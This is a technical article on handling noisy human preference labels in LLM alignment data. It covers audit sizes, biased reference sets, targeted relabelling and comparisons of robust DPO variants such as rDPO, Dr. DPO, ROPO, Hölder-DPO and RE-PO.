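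Fujisawa and colleagues rank pairs without clean labels or gradients for each pair, which saves labeling and computation. Their training loss, Hölder-DPO, gives a label less and less weight as the model's probability for it approaches zero. The trained model's probability for each label then serves as the suspicion score. They report that removing pairs flagged this way from Anthropic's HH data improved several alignment methods. Without verified labels, though, a practitioner can't directly check whether the model's confident judgments are correct.

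### Targeted relabelling

People can also use a suspicion score to choose which pairs to check. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) proposed this for spam filtering, where checking the most influential emails repaired the dataset faster than checking random emails or those with the highest training loss.

Min and colleagues found a similar advantage on the original HH-RLHF labels. Human reviewers judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones.

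| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Flipping all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong. If the reviewers are right, having people check the labels finds the same 47 errors without changing the correct ones. It also finds 3.6 times as many errors as checking random pairs.

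Human checks are most valuable where the detector is unsure. If a label has a 95% chance of being wrong, flipping it leaves a 5% chance of error, so an annotator who is wrong 10% of the time would do worse. If the chance is 50%, the same annotator cuts the expected error to 10%. The detector in the running example flags 24,000 of 100,000 pairs. If the annotators' errors were independent of the detector's, having them relabel the flagged pairs would reduce the noise to 6.4%, compared with 12% for automatic flipping.

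*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. They flip the labels that the scores most strongly contradict, send the next pairs in the ranking to people, and keep the labels that the scores clearly support. They train the next reward model on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, then repeat the process. People also check a small sample of the most strongly supported labels (under 0.1% of the data) to make sure the language model's labels broadly match their preferences.

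The researchers report that on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, this procedure matched the quality of full human annotation with only 6–7% of the human labels. DPO models trained on the resulting data outperformed models trained on all the human labels. But the researchers measured accuracy against the datasets' own human labels, so if a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels are reversed, a procedure that matched them perfectly would reproduce those errors.

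## How the size and make-up of the reference set change the result

The number of clean pairs a team needs depends on how it will use them. Fifty may be enough to train a detector, but measuring how many wrong labels the detector catches can take more than a thousand. If the reference set leaves out the pairs that annotators tend to get wrong, the resulting estimate will be biased, and adding more pairs of the same kind will make it more precise without correcting the bias.

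### How many labels each job needs

An auditor needs roughly $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/h^2$ relevant pairs to measure a proportion $p$ to within $\pm h$ with 95% confidence. For a noise rate near 20% and a margin of five percentage points, that comes to 246 pairs. The table uses this five-point margin for every measurement. No such formula exists for training, so the last three rows give sizes from experiments.

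| Job | Arithmetic or source | Careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| One global noise rate near 20% | 1.96² × 0.16 / 0.05² | 246 |
| A separate rate for each of five groups | 5 × 246 | 1,230 |
| Detector recall near 80%, in a pool with 20% noise | 246 / 0.20 | 1,230 |
| Detector recall near 80%, in a pool with 5% noise | 246 / 0.05 | 4,920 |
| Training a surrogate to detect wrong labels | PerpCorrect experiment | about 50 |
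| Training a network to weight pairs | Sizes that Qu and colleagues used | 256–512 |
| Training a network to predict noise rates | CleanRM on UltraFeedback, where gains levelled off | roughly 1,900–7,700 rated answers |

A global noise rate needs the fewest reference pairs to estimate, but noisier pools need larger audits. With 246 pairs and 20% noise, the estimate of the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ will usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7, within a sixth of the true value of 0.6. The same relative precision takes about 80 pairs at 10% noise, 730 at 30% and 3,300 at 40%, because the factor gets smaller as the noise rises.

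A global noise rate can also help a method that uses no clean set. SelectiveRM discards the training examples that fit worst, and Pan and colleagues found that the best share to keep falls as noise rises. They suggest keeping about $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate, which a small audit can estimate.

Estimating separate rates requires auditing more pairs because each group needs its own sample. The table assumes that the auditor draws a fixed number of pairs from each group. If the auditor drew at random from the whole pool instead, they would have to audit about 2,460 pairs to get 246 from a group that makes up 10% of the pool.

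A detector's recall depends only on the pairs with wrong labels. The running audit of 400 pairs has just 80 of those, so the detector's recall of 80% has an interval of 70–87%. Auditing more flagged pairs would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the wrong labels the detector missed, and the audit contains only 16 of those.

### From 10 to 200 clean pairs in PerpCorrect

Kong and colleagues tested how many clean pairs PerpCorrect needs. They used about 12,000 training pairs from Golden HH with 40% of the labels flipped, and trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on the corrected data.

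| Clean pairs | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81.40% |
| 20 | 88.26% |
| 30 | 94.21% |
| 40 | 94.21% |
| 50 | 95.43% |
| 100 | 95.43% |
| 200 | 96.04% |

Increasing the reference set from 10 clean pairs to 50 raised accuracy by 14 points, or about 92 of the 654 test pairs. Increasing it from 50 to 200 added only about four more correctly ranked test pairs. Kong and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs in this experiment, but in their main experiment at the same flip rate the standard deviation was 0.63 points, about the size of the gain from 50 to 200.

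In the main experiment, rDPO reached 90.45% under the same conditions. PerpCorrect therefore did worse than rDPO with 10 or 20 clean pairs and better with 30 or more. The paper doesn't report how many clean pairs were used to set rDPO's assumed noise rate, so the two methods may not have used the same number.

PerpCorrect can work with so few clean pairs because they are only needed to start the process. In each later round, the surrogate adds another 2% of the pool, or about 240 pairs, to its training data, and these soon outnumber the clean pairs. If the surrogate can rank most answers correctly after training on the first 50 pairs, most of the labels it adds will be right. With only 10, its early rankings are probably less accurate, and later rounds train on its errors.

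The same 50 pairs would be far too few to measure the noise rate. If 20 of them had wrong labels in the pool, the interval would be 28–54%. A team that trains a surrogate on 50 pairs still needs a separate, much larger set to test how well the surrogate works.

### Thousands of clean ratings in CleanRM

CleanRM's clean set of single-answer ratings is 5% of the training data. Pan and colleagues tried using between 20% and 100% of the clean set, at noise rates from 5% to 20%.

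On UltraFeedback, accuracy improved as the clean set grew to about 60% of the full set, then levelled off. The clean set's size made almost no difference at 5% noise but a clear difference at 15%. This fits the correction formula, which divides by $1-\mu-\nu$. The divisor is 0.9 when both error rates are 5% and 0.6 when both are 20%, so mistakes in the estimated rates affect the result more when noise is higher.

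The pattern held only partly on PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding clean data maintained or improved $R^2$ at noise rates up to 15%, but at 20% $R^2$ barely changed. Pan and colleagues suggest that the noisy training data was the main obstacle at that rate.

The researchers conclude that a small number of clean ratings is enough, but they give the size of the reference set as a fraction. The table converts these fractions into approximate counts. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, usually with four answers each, and the researchers don't say how many of the answers they used.

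| Dataset | Full clean set | 60% of it | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, one answer per prompt | 3,200 | 1,920 | 640 |
| UltraFeedback, four answers per prompt | 12,800 | 7,680 | 2,560 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, at least 30,000 dialogues | 1,500 or more | 900 or more | 300 or more |

The gains on UltraFeedback therefore levelled off at several times, perhaps almost 20 times, the 400 pairs in the running audit. A smaller set may still be good enough. With 20% of the clean set and 20% noise, $R^2$ on UltraFeedback stayed above 0.47. In the main comparison, where the noise level may have been different, it was 0.483 with the full clean set and 0.383 without correction. The experiment didn't include sets below 20% of the clean set, so it gives no estimate for a team with only 50 or 100 clean ratings.

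### Why the curves don't carry over to a mixed pool

Neither experiment shows how many labels a team would need for a pool that mixes topics such as coding, translation and tax law. Kong and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations from Golden HH and flipped labels uniformly, so any clean pair was about as useful as any other. In a mixed pool, a small random set will miss some kinds of prompt altogether. A random set of 50 pairs has a 36% chance of missing a topic that makes up 2% of the pool, and a 61% chance of missing one that makes up 1%.

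UltraFeedback's prompts are more varied, but the simulated noise was probably simpler than real noise. Each rating's chance of flipping depended on one reward model's prediction, so a network that learns this rule can apply it to every topic. Real annotators might be reliable on code and unreliable on law even where a reward model gives the same prediction for both.

Pan and colleagues also drew the clean set from the same data as the noisy one and used the original labels as the truth. In their earlier paper, they justify trusting those labels because they found little noise in these datasets. A team that collects its clean ratings separately can't be sure they will match the noisy data as closely.

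Average scores can also hide a failure on a rare topic. If accuracy on 2% of the test pairs fell from 95% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, or six pairs in Kong and colleagues' test set. A curve can therefore level off while the model still gets a rare topic wrong.

### When a reference set represents the pool

Qu and colleagues prove that learned weights can undo label noise if every kind of pair can enter the reference set and a given pair's chance of selection doesn't depend on which answer is truly better.

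Bayes' rule shows why the true label must not matter. Let $s_1$ be a pair's chance of selection when $y_1$ is truly better and $s_2$ its chance when $y_2$ is. In the reference set, the clean probability that $y_1$ wins is

$$P^*_{\text{ref}} = \frac{s_1P^*}{s_1P^* + s_2(1-P^*)}.$$

If $s_1 = s_2$, they cancel and the reference set gives the right probability, $P^*$. But suppose $y_1$ should win 80% of clean comparisons, and an editor throws out half of the careful labels for $y_2$ because they look surprising. Then $s_2$ is half of $s_1$, and $y_1$ wins 89% of the comparisons in the reference set.

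A small reference set may contain too few pairs of some kinds, even if every kind has some chance of being selected. If a topic makes up 1% of the pool, a random set of 256 pairs would contain two or three pairs from it on average, which is too few for a weighting network to learn much about the topic. The set would also have an 8% chance of containing none.

A reference set that meets both conditions gives the right clean preferences for each kind of pair, but does not guarantee the right average noise rate. An auditor who deliberately includes more hard pairs meets both conditions but will still overestimate the average noise rate unless they reweight the pairs.

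Qu and colleagues suggest that an unrepresentative clean set may partly explain why weights learned from 256 or 512 clean pairs did no better overall than their method without clean labels. They did not test this, and remaining errors in their clean labels could also explain the result.

### An audit that discards hard pairs

Suppose half the pairs in a pool are easy to judge and have 5% wrong labels, while the other half are hard and have 35%. The overall noise rate is 20%. If the annotators set the hard pairs aside as unclear and the auditor counts only the rest, the auditor will report a noise rate of 5%.

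A larger audit would not reveal the mistake. With 400 easy pairs, the interval would be about 3–8%. With 4,000, it would narrow to 4.4–5.7% but be no closer to the true rate of 20%. If annotators skipped only half of the hard pairs, the estimate would still be too low, at 15%.

The error can lead a team to the wrong decision about cleaning. If the detector with 80% recall and 10% false alarms works equally well on both halves, flipping the labels it flags would cut the noise from 20% to 12%. A team that believed the noise rate was 5% would expect flipping to raise it to 10.5% and would leave the labels unchanged.

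The effect on a corrected loss is more complicated. The table shows what a model with enough data would learn about an answer that wins 80% of clean comparisons.

| Assumed noise rate | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, from the faulty audit | 80% | 60% |
| 20%, the true average | 95% | 65% |
| Each half's own rate | 80% | 80% |

Using the true average helps the hard pairs by only five points and makes the model overconfident about the easy ones. The model's log loss on clean labels is slightly worse with the true average (0.60) than with the faulty rate (0.55). Correcting the audit therefore lowers this loss only if the team also measures the two halves separately and gives each its own rate.

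### How reference sets come to differ from the pool

Auditors who drop ties can discard hard pairs without meaning to. Annotators choose "tie" when neither answer is better, but also when one is slightly better and they can't tell which. In an audit of 200 easy and 200 hard pairs from the pool above, 80 labels are wrong. If annotators call 60 of the hard pairs ties, regardless of whether the old label was right, dropping them leaves 59 wrong labels among 340 pairs, and the estimate falls from 20% to 17%. Asking annotators which way they lean would keep those pairs in the audit, but many of the answers would be little better than guesses.

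Teams also build reference sets from prompts they wrote or selected for clarity. Clear prompts are easier to judge, so if these pairs come from the pool, a paired audit of them will report too little noise. If the clean pairs are separate from the pool, the team may estimate the noise rate by comparing a classifier's accuracy on the two sets, and that estimate will be too high. Suppose the classifier matches 71% of the noisy labels and is right on 95% of the curated pairs, but would be right on only 85% of clean pairs that resemble the pool. The formula then gives a noise rate of $(0.95-0.71)/0.90$, or 27%, instead of the true 20%, because it counts the difference in difficulty as noise.

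A reference set can also go out of date when a newer model writes the answers. If an older model often failed completely, many of the old pairs have an obvious winner. The new model's answers may be closer in quality and harder to compare. In the noise model of Gao and colleagues, the chance of a wrong label is about 5% when the gap in reward is three times the noise scale γ, and 27% when the gap equals γ. An audit of the old answers could therefore greatly underestimate the noise in the new labels.

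A team may also have an expert in only one field. In the earlier pool, 15% of the labels on everyday topics and 65% of those on tax law were wrong. A tax lawyer who audited only the tax questions would report an error rate of 65%. Using that rate in rDPO for the whole pool would in effect reverse every label, including those on everyday topics, most of which were right. If an audit of one field gives an extreme rate, the team should measure the rest of the pool before changing anything there.

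### Drawing, weighting and refreshing the set

A random draw from the pool prevents most of these problems if the annotators label every pair drawn or the auditor records the ones they skip. If annotators skip 200 of 400 pairs and the auditor finds 10 wrong labels among the rest, the whole sample could contain anywhere from 10 to 210 wrong labels, a noise rate between 2.5% and 52.5%. This range is too wide for choosing a correction, but reporting it is less misleading than confidently reporting the 5% rate found among the labeled pairs. Having specialists label a random subset of the skipped pairs would narrow the range.

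Random drawing still leaves few pairs from small groups, so an auditor who needs a rate for each group should stratify, drawing a fixed number from each. Stratifying only slightly improves the precision of the average. In the pool of easy and hard pairs, drawing 200 from each half gives a margin of error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for 400 pairs drawn without regard to difficulty.

Reweighting can also correct an existing reference set, but only for differences that the team has recorded, and only if every group has some audited pairs. Suppose a reference set has too many coding prompts and contains only easy pairs. Weighting by topic would correct the share of coding prompts but leave the estimated noise rate at 5%, because every topic would still be missing its hard pairs.

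An LLM judge is a cheap way to check whether the reference set is missing groups. In the earlier example, the judge contradicted 31% of the old labels in a random audit and 30% in the rest of the pool, which is well within sampling error. If the auditor had kept only easy pairs, 5% of them with wrong labels, a judge with the same error rates would have contradicted about 22% of the labels in the audit. With 400 pairs, chance can't explain a gap of eight or nine points. The check can miss differences that don't affect how often the judge contradicts the labels, so a close match doesn't prove that the set is representative.

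When new data enter the pool, the reference set needs new pairs too. Suppose a team adds 50,000 pairs with 30% wrong labels to its original 100,000 with 20%. The noise rate of the combined pool rises to 23%, but the old audit still gives 20%. Auditing 200 random pairs from the new batch would measure its noise rate to within about six points. Comparing that rate with the old audit of 400 pairs would usually reveal a ten-point rise between batches, but not a five-point one.

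An apparent rise in the error rate can also come from a change of annotators, since a stricter group may find more errors in the same data. To separate the two causes, the team can ask the new annotators to relabel some pairs from the old audit without seeing the earlier labels. If they find more errors in those pairs than the first group did, at least part of the rise comes from the annotators rather than the new data.

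## Choosing settings and checking that denoising helped

Almost every correction has a setting to choose, such as the assumed noise rate, a detector's threshold or the share of pairs to drop. Practitioners usually train a model with each candidate setting and compare the models on held-out pairs. Because clean pairs are scarce, practitioners benefit from knowing when noisy pairs are good enough for this comparison.

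### When noisy labels are good enough

Suppose the flips are uniform and a model picks the truly better answer in a share $a$ of pairs. The earlier two-accuracy formula then gives

$$\text{noisy accuracy} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

With 20% noise, models that are right on 80% and 75% of clean pairs score 68% and 65% on noisy ones. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same at any noise rate below 50%. At 20% noise, about 560 noisy pairs distinguish the two models as well as 200 clean pairs would, and a team with 100,000 noisy pairs can easily set aside 10,000.

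The formula also implies that even a perfect model matches only a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the noisy labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. If an audit finds 20% noise but a model matches 85% of the held-out labels, above the 80% expected of a perfect model, either the audit overestimated the noise or the model has learned to predict the annotators' mistakes.

Uneven noise can reverse the order of two models. In the pool where 15% of everyday labels and 65% of tax labels are wrong, if two models differ only on tax, the better one can score lower.

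| | Clean accuracy, everyday (90% of pairs) | Clean accuracy, tax (10%) | Overall clean accuracy | Overall noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 79.0% | 68.3% |

Model A is worse, but it scores higher on the noisy labels because it repeats the annotators' mistakes about tax. A larger noisy set would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

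Log loss on noisy labels favours no correction, as the earlier comparison of assumed rates showed, so noisy labels are also unreliable for judging how confident the model should be. A team therefore needs clean labels to choose settings if the noise may be uneven or if the predicted probabilities matter.

### Comparing two models on 200 clean pairs

If a model is right on 80% of 200 clean pairs, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way. If a second model scores 75% on a different 200 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

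Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose only the first model is right on 20 of the 200 pairs and only the second is right on 10. The difference is still five points, but its standard error falls to 2.7 points, which would otherwise take more than twice as many pairs. Even so, if the models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 10% of the time.

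If the models disagree on 15% of pairs, as they do here, a team needs about 460 clean pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a two-point difference, it needs about 2,900.

### Trying many settings on one small set

The best score among many candidates is usually partly luck. If ten settings produced equally accurate models, and any two of those models disagreed on 15% of pairs, the best score would be on average about three percentage points too high with 200 clean pairs and six points too high with 50.

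The gain from RE-PO, a method that estimates annotators' reliability during training, depended on its settings. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight combinations of the initial reliability and the speed at which the estimate changes. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers. Plain DPO scored 28.5%, the best combination scored 35.5%, and the other seven scored between 30.1% and 33.4%. The headline gain of 7.0 points comes from the best combination, while the others gained 2.8 points on average. All eight beat DPO, so RE-PO probably does help here, but the headline score comes from the same benchmark used to compare the settings.

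When the noise is close to uniform, a team can use 10,000 noisy pairs to narrow ten candidates to two or three, because the winner's score would be only about 0.4 points too high. It can then choose among those with its clean tuning pairs.

### Checks before trusting a gain

The first check is to train with the assumed noise rate set to each end of its interval, 16% and 24% in the running audit. If the corrected model beats plain DPO at one end and loses at the other, the audit is too small to show that the correction helps.

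For a method that trains on the reference pairs, such as PerpCorrect or learned weights, the team can draw several random halves of the reference set and repeat the procedure with each. Comparing the pairs flagged in each run takes much less compute than training a language model every time. If detectors trained on different halves flag mostly different labels, the flags depend on which pairs were in the set. Agreement is weaker evidence that the flags are correct, because the same annotators' biases affect every half.

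Results also vary between training runs on identical data. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B three more times with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and the AlpacaEval 2 score varied by ±1.37 points. A two-point gain from a single run of each method is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

The team should run the final comparison only once, on the untouched part of the reference set. If it changes a setting after seeing the result and tests again, it has used those pairs for tuning.

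The team should also report results by group, since an average can hide a loss on tax pairs. A random test set of 300 pairs would include only about 30 tax pairs, so the standard error of a tax accuracy near 70% would be about eight percentage points. Drawing 150 pairs from each group would reduce it to less than four.

Two baselines are essential: plain DPO on the uncorrected pool, tuned as carefully as the new method, and DPO on only the 700 clean pairs outside the test part. By the earlier rough rule, 100,000 pairs with 20% noise are worth 36,000 clean ones, so training on 700 clean pairs should do much worse. But 10,000 pairs with 40% noise are worth only 400 clean ones, and the team might do better to discard that pool. If the method drops pairs, dropping the same number at random is a useful third baseline.

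A corrected model can also win simply because it has moved further from the starting model. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* by measuring the KL divergence between each trained model and the starting one. With 40% of labels flipped, their method moved the model slightly less than DPO did (a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32) but had a higher win rate, so a larger change doesn't explain the gain.

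### Four methods that need no reference set

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, is one of four that work without clean labels. It replaces the average DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the recorded label. This gives less weight to labels that the model considers improbable. Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against a worst case, but the formula actually chooses the weighting that best fits the model's current predictions. In the earlier example, where the model scores the truly better answer 2 points higher, DPO gives a reversed label seven times the weight of a correct one. With the default setting of $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO gives them equal weight, so the more numerous correct labels win. The best $\beta'$ falls as noise rises, so choosing it well still takes some knowledge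 of the noise.

ROPO alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20% of the pool. Its loss adds a penalty, $\alpha\,\sigma(-m)$, to the DPO loss, with $\alpha = 14$ in the main experiments. Liang and colleagues prove that uniform flips below 50% don't change which model minimizes this penalty, because the penalty is lowest when the model predicts the more frequent winner with certainty. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities may protect minority preferences. For each dropped pair, the model also generates new answers to the prompt, and ROPO adds a pair that ranks one of the original answers above a new one.

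Hölder-DPO, the method that Fujisawa and colleagues use to flag labels, also estimates the noise rate. Let $s$ be the trained model's probability for a recorded label, and let a bar denote an average over the pool. Their estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{s}\;\overline{s^{\gamma}}}{\overline{s^{1+\gamma}}},$$

where γ is a setting with a default of 2. This is exact if every correct label has the same probability and every wrong one has a probability of zero. But suppose no labels are corrupted, the better answer wins 80% of comparisons, and the model has learned this perfectly. Then 80% of the labels have a probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and the formula reports 14% noise. It has counted honest disagreement as error.

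RE-PO gives each annotator $k$ a noise rate $\varepsilon_k$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, $c = \dfrac{(1-\varepsilon_k)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon_k)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon_k\,\sigma(-m)}$.
2. Train the model on the recorded label with weight $c$ and on its reverse with weight $1-c$.
3. Set $\varepsilon_k$ to the average of $1-c$ over that annotator's labels.

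The net pull towards the recorded label is $c-\sigma(m)$. With a noise rate of 10% and a margin of −2, $c$ is 0.55 and the pull is 0.43, about half of DPO's 0.88. At a margin of −4, $c$ is 0.14 and the pull falls to 0.12, compared with 0.98 for DPO.

Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true noise rates if the model's preferences already match the true ones exactly. This is a strong assumption, because the training is meant to teach the model those preferences. If the model has instead learned the noisy preferences, the same updates converge to a noise rate of zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, and they start with models that others had already trained to follow instructions.

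The table shows what a flexible model with unlimited data would learn with each loss about the answer that wins 80% of clean comparisons and 68% of recorded ones.

| Method | What replaces the reference set | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | Labels that the model finds improbable are more likely to be wrong | Approaches 100% |
| ROPO's loss, $\alpha = 14$ | Flips are uniform and below 50%, and the share to drop is roughly right | 94% |
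| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 2$ | The model can match the true preferences, and wrong labels then have a probability near zero | Approaches 100% |
| RE-PO | The model's preferences are already accurate | 80% if the estimated noise rate is right, 68% if it falls to zero |

Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO are designed to rank answers correctly, but they make the model overestimate how often people agree. These three methods and RE-PO all use the model's own predictions to judge which labels to trust. On the tax pairs, where the better answer wins only 41% of recorded comparisons, the other three would learn the wrong order. RE-PO could avoid this if separate annotators labelled the tax pairs and the model already ranked those answers correctly.

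### How the methods compare in tests

No test in these papers includes all four methods. The table lists win rates in per cent. The judges and opponents vary between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | Hölder-DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, 40% flips, Pythia-2.8B | 49.0 | 53.5 | 61.7 | – | – | – |
| OASST1, 40% flips, Ministral-8B | 58.0 | 57.4 | 60.6 | – | 63.1 | – |
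| UltraFeedback, 40% flips, Mistral-7B | 82.7 | 83.2 | – | 87.7 | – | – |
| TL;DR, 40% flips, Llama-2-7B | 35.2 | 46.0 | – | 79.2 | – | – |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no added flips, Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 28.1 | – | – | 30.1 | 35.5 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no added flips, Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 37.3 | – | – | 39.3 | 44.1 |

In every row, the researchers who proposed the winning method ran the test. When Cao and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO, it beat DPO by 1.6 points with one model and lost by 1.5 with the other.

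Two of the largest gains look odd. Dr. DPO's win rate on HH rose from 56.7% with no added label flips to 61.7% with 40%, although its accuracy on test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. More noise shouldn't improve a model, so the win rates in this test probably vary by several points for other reasons. ROPO's win rate on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B barely changed as noise increased, at 78.8% with no added flips, 78.0% with 20% and 79.2% with 40%. Much of its lead may therefore come from the extra pairs it creates, in which the original answer is always preferred, whatever its label was.

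Other groups have tested Dr. DPO more often. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and found that Dr. DPO performed best among the existing methods it tested. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels randomly flipped. Dr. DPO scored 27.4% on the length-adjusted measure, compared with 25.1% for SimPO and 27.8% for their own method, GAPO.

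Cho and colleagues also flipped labels based on answer length, so that the labels favoured shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO. A likely reason is that the model learned the bias early, and Dr. DPO then gave less weight to the correct labels that contradicted it.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) compared DPO and Dr. DPO with a new method, DPO-PRO, at label flip rates of 30% and 60%. As scored by an LLM judge, DPO-PRO tended to do worse than both at 30% and better than both at 60%. But at 60%, most labels are wrong, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

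### What published tests supply in advance

Most of these experiments flip labels at a known rate in data that the researchers treat as clean, so the known rate leaves out any errors the data already had. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels brought the total noise to 26%. A researcher who then gives rDPO a rate of 20% has set it too low, and rDPO learns as if 10% of the labels were still wrong.

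Random errors in the test labels also shrink the reported differences between methods. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy against HH's test labels, where DPO scored 63.6% without added flips and Dr. DPO 66.2%. If a quarter of those test labels were reversed at random, the accuracies against correct labels would be about 77% and 82%, and the gap would be twice as large. If the errors were systematic, the worse method could even score higher.

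Wu and colleagues warn that data with "0% flipped" labels can still be noisy. They take Dr. DPO's better performance in that setting as a sign that HH contains wrong labels, and Liang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from ROPO's results on other datasets. A method can also improve a model by limiting memorisation or, like ROPO, by adding new pairs, so only relabelling can show how many of the original labels were wrong.

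Researchers often remove hard cases or supply knowledge that a practitioner wouldn't have.

| Test | What the researchers removed or supplied | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO and Hölder-DPO on IMDb | Removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less | The test leaves out close calls, where real annotators make most mistakes |
| Hölder-DPO on Golden HH | Used a dataset whose preferred answers GPT-4 had written | A model can recognise the preferred answer by its style |
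| CleanRM | Treated dataset scores, converted to 0 or 1, as the truth | Mistakes in the original scores count as correct |
| RE-PO's estimates of reliability | Treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth | The test measures agreement with GPT-4o |

These choices matter most for Hölder-DPO, which assumes that wrong labels are very unlikely under the right model. Removing close calls makes that assumption much more realistic. Even so, its noise estimates on IMDb fell behind the true rate once that rate passed 20%. At a true rate of 40%, it estimated 24% with the default γ of 2 and 41% with γ at 6. Fujisawa and colleagues say that tuning γ to the true rate works best but that this rate is usually unknown. A paired audit could supply the missing rate.

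On Golden HH, the estimates were nearly perfect at every flip rate. On the original HH data, the method estimated 25% noise, matching the reversal rate Yeh and colleagues found by relabelling. Given the IMDb results, though, the true rate could still be much higher.

### Tests on naturally occurring noise

Cao and colleagues come closest to testing on real human noise. They trained models on MultiPref, which 227 people labeled, and used RE-PO to estimate a noise rate for each person. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains held when a different language model was the judge. However, the benchmark doesn't show whether the annotators with higher estimated noise rates were careless or had different preferences.

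Real errors also include problems that random flips don't imitate. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected pairs that Hölder-DPO had flagged in HH and found many in which both answers complied with a prompt that a model should refuse, so reversing the label wouldn't help. Plain DPO trained without the flagged pairs did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset, so here cleaning the data worked better than changing the loss.

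*DeDPO* (2026) compared methods for image generation using image pairs labelled by a vision-language model, whose errors were systematic. Plain DPO did better than label smoothing, a distributionally robust loss and a third alternative. The result may not carry over to text, but it fits Cho and colleagues' finding that a robust loss can do harm when errors are systematic.

MultiPref would allow a more direct test, because experts and crowdworkers labelled the same pairs. Researchers could train on the crowdworkers' labels, with and without a correction, and measure accuracy on held-out pairs where the experts agree. A practitioner can run the same comparison on the untouched part of a reference set. If that part has 300 pairs and the two models disagree on 15% of them, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the test can confirm only fairly large gains.
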